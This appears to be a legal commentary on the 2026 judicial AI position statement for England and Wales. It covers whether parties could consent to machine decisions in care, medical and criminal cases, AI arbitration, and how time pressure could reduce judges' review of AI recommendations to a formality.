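On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which states that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report on the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

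Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement shortly before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its central rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judge remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled. Pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis, and tested how much human checking the results need.

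The statement rules out machine-made decisions by English courts for now. But it is the judges' own policy, which they will keep under review, and Parliament has not made it law. It also applies only to work done by or for judges, so it does not cover doctors, who settle most questions about life support without going to court, or jurors, who decide whether a killer lost control.

### Who could consent?

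Vos would let machines decide some cases, but only with the parties' fully informed consent. In Edinburgh, he added that people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", and only after a careful debate and a change in the law.

In a care case, the parties normally include the local authority, the parents and the child. A baby can't agree to anything, so the guardian who represents her interests in court would presumably have to agree for her. The guardian would be giving up a protection that belongs to the child, who might ask at 18 why no judge had considered her case. The mother's consent would also be doubtful, because if she sees her baby for a few hours a week while she waits for a judge, she may agree to almost anything that ends the wait.

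An adult could consent in advance to a machine's decision about life support, much as she can refuse treatment in advance, but her consent would hardly be fully informed. If she signs a form at 50 and falls ill at 80, she can't know when she signs which model will decide or how reliable it will be. She couldn't appoint the machine as her attorney either, because English law requires an attorney for health decisions to be an adult human. If she has signed nothing, her relatives have no automatic power to consent for her.

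A defendant in custody can speak for himself, but he would be under pressure to choose a machine if it could hear his case tomorrow and a judge could hear it only in six months. The law already tolerates some pressure of this kind by offering defendants a shorter sentence for an early guilty plea, but a human judge still sentences those who plead guilty.

To give fully informed consent, a defendant would also need to know how the machine treats people like him. His lawyer might find out by running his case through it first. He would then tend to choose the machine when it was lenient, and the prosecution, which is also a party, would tend to refuse. The two sides might therefore agree less often as they became better informed. Vos has left open whether consent should be possible in criminal cases at all.

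### An easier case

Consent is much simpler in the American Arbitration Association's scheme, where an AI arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. Vos was not sure whether the scheme's limit was $25,000 or $50,000. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft award and is supposed to check the award's reasoning as well as its result.

In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) explains why such schemes don't unduly worry him. Parties to an arbitration already choose the procedure and the law that applies, so they can also choose a machine to decide. If an award made in England went badly wrong, the loser could try to challenge it in court on public policy grounds.

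Other features make these disputes easy. Only money is at stake, so a later payment can correct most mistakes, and the result seldom affects anyone who didn't agree to the process. The human arbitrator can also read every document the AI read. A judge who hadn't heard the offender speak would be much less able to check a recommended sentence.

Even in arbitration, parties may not consent freely. Vos thinks clauses providing for AI arbitration could become widespread, and a small roofing firm that signs a large builder's standard contract may have little choice about accepting them. Also, no one will pay an arbitrator to spend days checking a draft award in a $10,000 dispute.

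### A judge with 1,000 recommendations

The weak point in all these rules is that people lack time to check the machine's work, which is why Vos expects a judge given 1,000 recommendations to approve them.

In an example with invented figures, a judge working alone spends two hours studying each case file and half an hour writing her reasons. A machine then gives her recommendations with written reasons in 1,000 cases, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. She can study each file before approving the recommendation, or skim each recommendation for six minutes.

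| Invented example | Full check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Time for 1,000 cases | 2,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Mistakes caught | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes approved | 10 | 40 |

If the judge works 1,500 hours a year, the full check takes her 16 months and the quick check about three weeks. The cases would have taken her 2,500 hours without the machine, so the full check saves only a fifth of her time. A court that buys the machine to clear a backlog will want to save far more, which the judge can do only by spending less time on each file.

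A more accurate machine would increase the pressure on her to skim. If only five recommendations were wrong and she still caught four-fifths of them, she would spend 500 hours on the full check for each mistake she found, instead of 50. Approving quickly would also do less harm, because she would miss four mistakes instead of 40. The court would then have a reasonable argument for letting her skim, and the machine would in effect decide nearly every case.

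None of the rules clearly prevents a judge from approving a machine's recommended sentence without examining it carefully. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that someone be able to override the system, but it sets no minimum time for deciding whether to do so. Its strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. That check doesn't cover sentencing recommendations, which a judge can approve alone.

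The British Act comes closer, because it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, says human review must be more than a token gesture. But the Act barely defines "meaningful", and it lets ministers decide by regulation what counts. If a judge's six minutes were not enough, the safeguards would usually apply, but the decision would be unlawful only if it broke another rule, such as the one on sensitive data.

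The judges' own statement is stricter, since a judge who skims has not really verified anything. But a signed judgment may look the same whether the judge spent two hours on it or six minutes, so the losing party would struggle to prove a breach. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions a minimum checking time or a limit on the number of cases.

Courts could make the duty easier to enforce. A judge could record her provisional view before she sees the recommendation. The court could also mix deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones, count how many she approves, and withdraw them before they affect anyone. A technical fault in Allegheny County's screening tool accidentally provided a similar test.

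### No special rule for the four decisions

None of these laws singles out Vos's four decisions. Data protection law classifies decisions by their effects and the data they use. The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so a program that drafts small claims decisions is in the same high-risk category as one that drafts adoption judgments. The position statement gives the same protection in a dispute over an unpaid bill as in sentencing for murder.

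Vos has proposed a right to "material human consideration" that would treat decisions that need empathy differently. For now, the four decisions have the same protection as every other case. If Parliament ever lets machines decide routine claims, it will have to specify which cases are not routine, because the current rules on AI don't list them.
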